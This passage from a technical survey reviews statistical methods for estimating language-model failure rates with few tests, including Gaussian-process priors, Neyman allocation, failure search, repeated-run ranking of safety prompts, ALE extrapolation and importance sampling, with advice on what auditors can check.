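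Smoothness contributes so little partly because the embeddings have many coordinates. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues reduced them to 16 coordinates, but 7 to 20 tests cannot cover a 16-dimensional space. If the length-scale is short, most questions are unrelated to any tested one, so their predictions stay at the prior mean. If it is long, the kernel treats all questions as nearly alike, and the estimate is close to a plain average.

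Better embeddings reduce the error but may not beat random sampling. With 50 tests on StrategyQA, the error ranged from 9.0 points with the weakest of four embedding models to 4.3 with the strongest. Gemini 2.5 Flash fails about 17% of those questions, so 50 random tests would also have an average error of about 4.3 points.

Adding the tested model's written reasoning to the embedding lowered the error on ToxicChat from 12.5 points to 0.1, but raised it on MMLU from 8.0 to 10.4. The evaluator still has to run the model on a question to obtain its reasoning, so this option saves only the grading.

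### When the prior is wrong

Other models' results can mislead when the new model is unlike them. For Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K, the kernel built from other models' scores gave an error of 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Huang and colleagues try to prevent this by grouping models by their results on other benchmarks and using only those in the new model's group. If the group has fewer than three models, they give no estimate. They found that a bad choice of earlier models can raise the error up to a hundredfold.

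They also prove a theorem about the effect of learning the prior from data. It assumes that the failure rates of all the models, old and new, are independent draws from one Gaussian process. With M questions, t tests and N earlier models, the learned prior then gives the same estimate on average as the true prior would. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two estimates differ by at most

√(κ + σ²) · √(4M(t + 1 + 2√(tL) + 2L − 2/N) / ((N − t − 2)δ)),

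where L = log(4M/δ), κ is an upper limit on the prior variance and σ² is the noise variance.

Huang and colleagues note that this bound is informative only if the number of earlier models grows faster than the number of questions. They suggest that a developer who tests many checkpoints of many model variants could meet this condition. However, the bound's constants are so large that, for 1,500 questions, 15 tests, δ = 0.05 and κ + σ² = 0.25, it drops below 100 percentage points only with about two million earlier models. The experiments had at most 15 earlier models, so N − t − 2 is negative for a budget of 15 tests and the theorem doesn't apply.

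ProEval's estimate therefore supports the average claim for one fixed benchmark if the new model resembles earlier ones. An auditor should ask for the estimate made before any tests, to see how much of the answer came from the prior. The auditor should also check whether the developer changed something that the data from earlier models don't cover, such as the training method or tools. A random sample of questions protects against both problems because the evaluator can use it to correct the kernel model's average error, as in the combined method of Cai and colleagues.

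Another way to avoid relying on the prior is to use predictions only to decide how many tests each group of questions gets. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups questions by semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, and uses a cheaper model to set the number of tests in each group. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

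The best allocation gives each group a number of tests proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. If half the questions have a failure rate of 50% and the other half 1%, the first half should get 83% of the tests. The evaluator then needs about half as many tests as with random sampling. This saving is much smaller than ProEval's, but it does not depend on the new model resembling the old ones.

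### Searching for failures

ProEval's second function is a form of level-set estimation. The evaluator tests the question with the largest variance among those for which μ(x) + βσ(x) is at least a chosen threshold. The parameter β controls how likely a failure must be before a question qualifies.

Embeddings were far more useful for finding failures than for estimating averages. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the StrategyQA questions and 30% of the GSM8K questions chosen using the raw-embedding kernel, compared with 17.3% and 7% of those chosen at random. The search needs only a rough ranking of the questions, whereas prediction errors directly affect an estimated average. Huang and colleagues also fitted the Gaussian process to earlier models' results, so similarity between texts may not explain the whole improvement.

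The evaluator can also give the most promising questions to a second language model and ask it to write harder ones. With Gemini 3 Pro as the writer, this raised the failure rate from 7.3% to 27.7% on new mathematics questions, but only from 30.3% to 40.3% on StrategyQA-style questions.

Some of these failures may be due to faulty questions. In one question that Huang and colleagues print as a failure, a boy has to divide 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls. Four of the researchers solved 80 generated questions by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave wrong answers or flawed reasoning on the eight that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong, so the researchers concluded that the reported failure rates are underestimates. Their check does not settle whether every question has a proper answer.

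A search can disprove the every-setting claim by finding a failure, but finding none does not prove any of the three claims without a separate argument about coverage. An auditor should ask what the search could not reach, and should not treat the failure rate among the chosen questions as an estimate of the rate for the whole pool.

### Predicting which prompts hide failures

A model that passes a safety prompt in a few runs may still fail it occasionally. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested whether a prompt's properties can predict such failures. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B five times on each of 5,694 safety prompts, then 150 times in a separate experiment.

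| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average but missed most of the prompts that can fail. The average claim and the most-settings claim differ in the same way.

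Broadwater and Broadwater then ranked the prompts that had passed all five runs. Their predictor is a set of decision trees rather than a kernel model. It uses each prompt's embedding and 35 text features, such as length and readability, and learns only from the five-run results. To prevent it from just matching near-copies, they never trained it on prompts with the same intent as the ones it scored.

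Of the 10% of prompts with the highest scores, 40.8% failed in the longer experiment for Qwen and 7.1% for Gemma. These rates are 2.54 and 1.87 times each model's average for all prompts that had passed five runs.

Much simpler rules that work more like a kernel did nearly as well. Ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five most similar failing prompts gave factors of 2.40 and 1.68. Ranking them by the share of failures among their 20 nearest neighbours gave 2.31 and 1.82. These results are better evidence than ProEval's averages that failure rates vary somewhat smoothly over embeddings, because the predictions use no other model's results.

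However, the smoothness is too weak to show that a prompt is safe. In the longer experiment, 589 of Qwen's 4,430 prompts outside the top tenth failed. This rate of 13.3% is only slightly below the 16.0% for the whole group. By the zero-failure rule, even a prompt that passed all 150 runs could have a failure rate of 2%.

Broadwater and Broadwater say that discovering failures efficiently does not certify safety. The ranking helps an evaluator decide where to test further, but it supports none of the three claims. An auditor who receives results from such a plan should ask for separate results on the randomly chosen prompts, because results on the top-ranked prompts overstate the benchmark's failure rate.

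The auditor should also check the automated judge. Its judgments matched a human's on 80% of 200 responses, and over 150 runs even a low false-alarm rate can make a safe prompt look like a hidden failure.

### Extrapolating from a model that fails more often

Estimating a failure rate near 10⁻⁵ by direct testing takes hundreds of thousands of runs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) does it with about 1,000 labelled runs. ALE relies on smoothness along a single path from the tested model to versions that fail more often, and it does not use a kernel.

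The path uses a base model and a fine-tuned version of it that fails less. For each possible next token u, let d(u) be its log-probability under the base model minus its log-probability under the fine-tuned model. A family of artificial models then has token probabilities proportional to

p_base(u) · exp(α d(u)).

α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the base model. Positive values move the model away from the base in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, so failures should become more common.

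In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B writes one line of code to compare two secret tokens. A plain equality test is a failure, because the time it takes can leak information about the secret. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample answers at several values of α without grading them, and measure how far each artificial model's output has moved from the base model's. This shows roughly where the failure rate stops rising at a steady pace.
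2. Choose a value of α just before that point, and run and grade 1,024 answers there. In the example, α is 4.5 and 124 answers fail, a rate of 12%.
3. Estimate the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, and follow a straight line back to α = 0 or α = −1.

One batch is enough for the slope because the failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. Differentiating its logarithm gives

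d log P/dα = the average, over failing answers, of d log p_α(answer)/dα.

The evaluator can compute the right-hand side from the token probabilities of the 124 failures.

The example extrapolates a long way, from α = 4.5 to α = −1. A slope of 1.7 would take the rate from 12% to about 10⁻⁵ over that distance, and an error of 0.2 in the slope would change the result by a factor of three. Curvature has a similar effect, and the evaluator can measure it only at the value of α used for the graded runs.

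Reichherzer and colleagues compared their estimates with direct counts for 41 targets, and 37 estimates were within a factor of three. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The misses include one estimate that was too high by a factor of five and another that was too low by a factor of eight, which is the worse mistake for a safety claim. For five of the 12 targets that involve whole functions rather than single expressions, the 95% interval for the ratio of the estimate to the direct count excluded the correct value, 1. These intervals account for random sampling error but not for a bend in the curve, so they cannot serve as a certificate's limits.

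The evaluator can get a second estimate from the same 1,024 answers. The evaluator multiplies each failure by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability under the artificial one, then averages over the batch. This method requires no straight line, but it works only if the artificial model fails in the same ways as the target. For one target, none of the failures found by direct testing appeared in the batch, and the estimate was about 77 times too low.

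ALE estimates an average failure rate for a single prompt or a distribution of prompts. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

The method also requires both models' token probabilities, which an outside auditor may not have. An auditor with access can test the straight-line assumption by grading a second batch at a smaller α, where failures are rarer but still common enough to count. The auditor should also check whether fine-tuning made this failure rare, because if it didn't, reversing the fine-tuning may not bring the failure back.

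### Importance sampling with a kernel model

Engineers who estimate the risk that a structure breaks also have to measure very rare failures. They commonly use importance sampling, in which they test mainly where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. If p(x) is the deployment distribution and the evaluator draws settings from another distribution q(x), a failure at setting x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures.

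The flawed document assistant fails half the time in a region that accounts for 1% of use. If the evaluator knows about the region and runs half of 1,000 tests there, each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so about 250 failures give an estimated failure rate of 250 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.5%. The standard error is 0.027 percentage points. Random sampling would need about 66,000 tests to match that standard error.

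*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to find such regions. After each batch, the model gives the probability that each setting fails. The next batch comes mostly from settings where this probability is high, and partly from p in case the model has missed a region. The final estimate combines the model's predictions with a correction from the real tests. In one example, a rotating shaft with five uncertain inputs fails with probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The method's estimate came close to this value with fewer than 100 evaluations, while random sampling would need about 213,000 on average to produce one failure.

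These savings come from smoothness over inputs, but they also require a numerical score. Each evaluation of the shaft returns a number that shows how close it is to breaking, so even a safe result indicates in which direction the danger lies. If the test returned only pass or fail, the first hundred results would almost certainly all be passes, and the model would have nothing to learn from. The numerical score also makes sudden failures easier to handle. The shaft goes from safe to broken at a sharp boundary, which no Matérn function could represent, but the score varies smoothly across that boundary.

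To get similar savings with a language model, an evaluator needs a score that changes before failures begin. The score could be the probability the model assigns to the first words of a harmful answer, or a grader's severity rating. An auditor should ask for evidence that the score predicts real failures, because a model could score well and still fail in a way the score does not measure.

Renganathan and Booth tested their method on problems with two to five continuous inputs. They list high dimension, discontinuities and discrete inputs as limitations, and prompts can involve all of these. They prove that the method finds every failure region as the number of tests grows without limit, but the proof gives no error bound for a fixed number of tests.

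The estimate supports the average claim for a known deployment distribution, but its standard error can be small even when the tests have missed a fault. Suppose the document assistant also always fails in a second region that accounts for 0.1% of use. The 500 tests outside the first region have a 60% chance of missing it. If they do miss it, the estimate would be too low by 0.1 percentage points, nearly four times the standard error. An auditor should therefore ask how many tests came from the deployment distribution, and what size of fault those tests alone could have detected.
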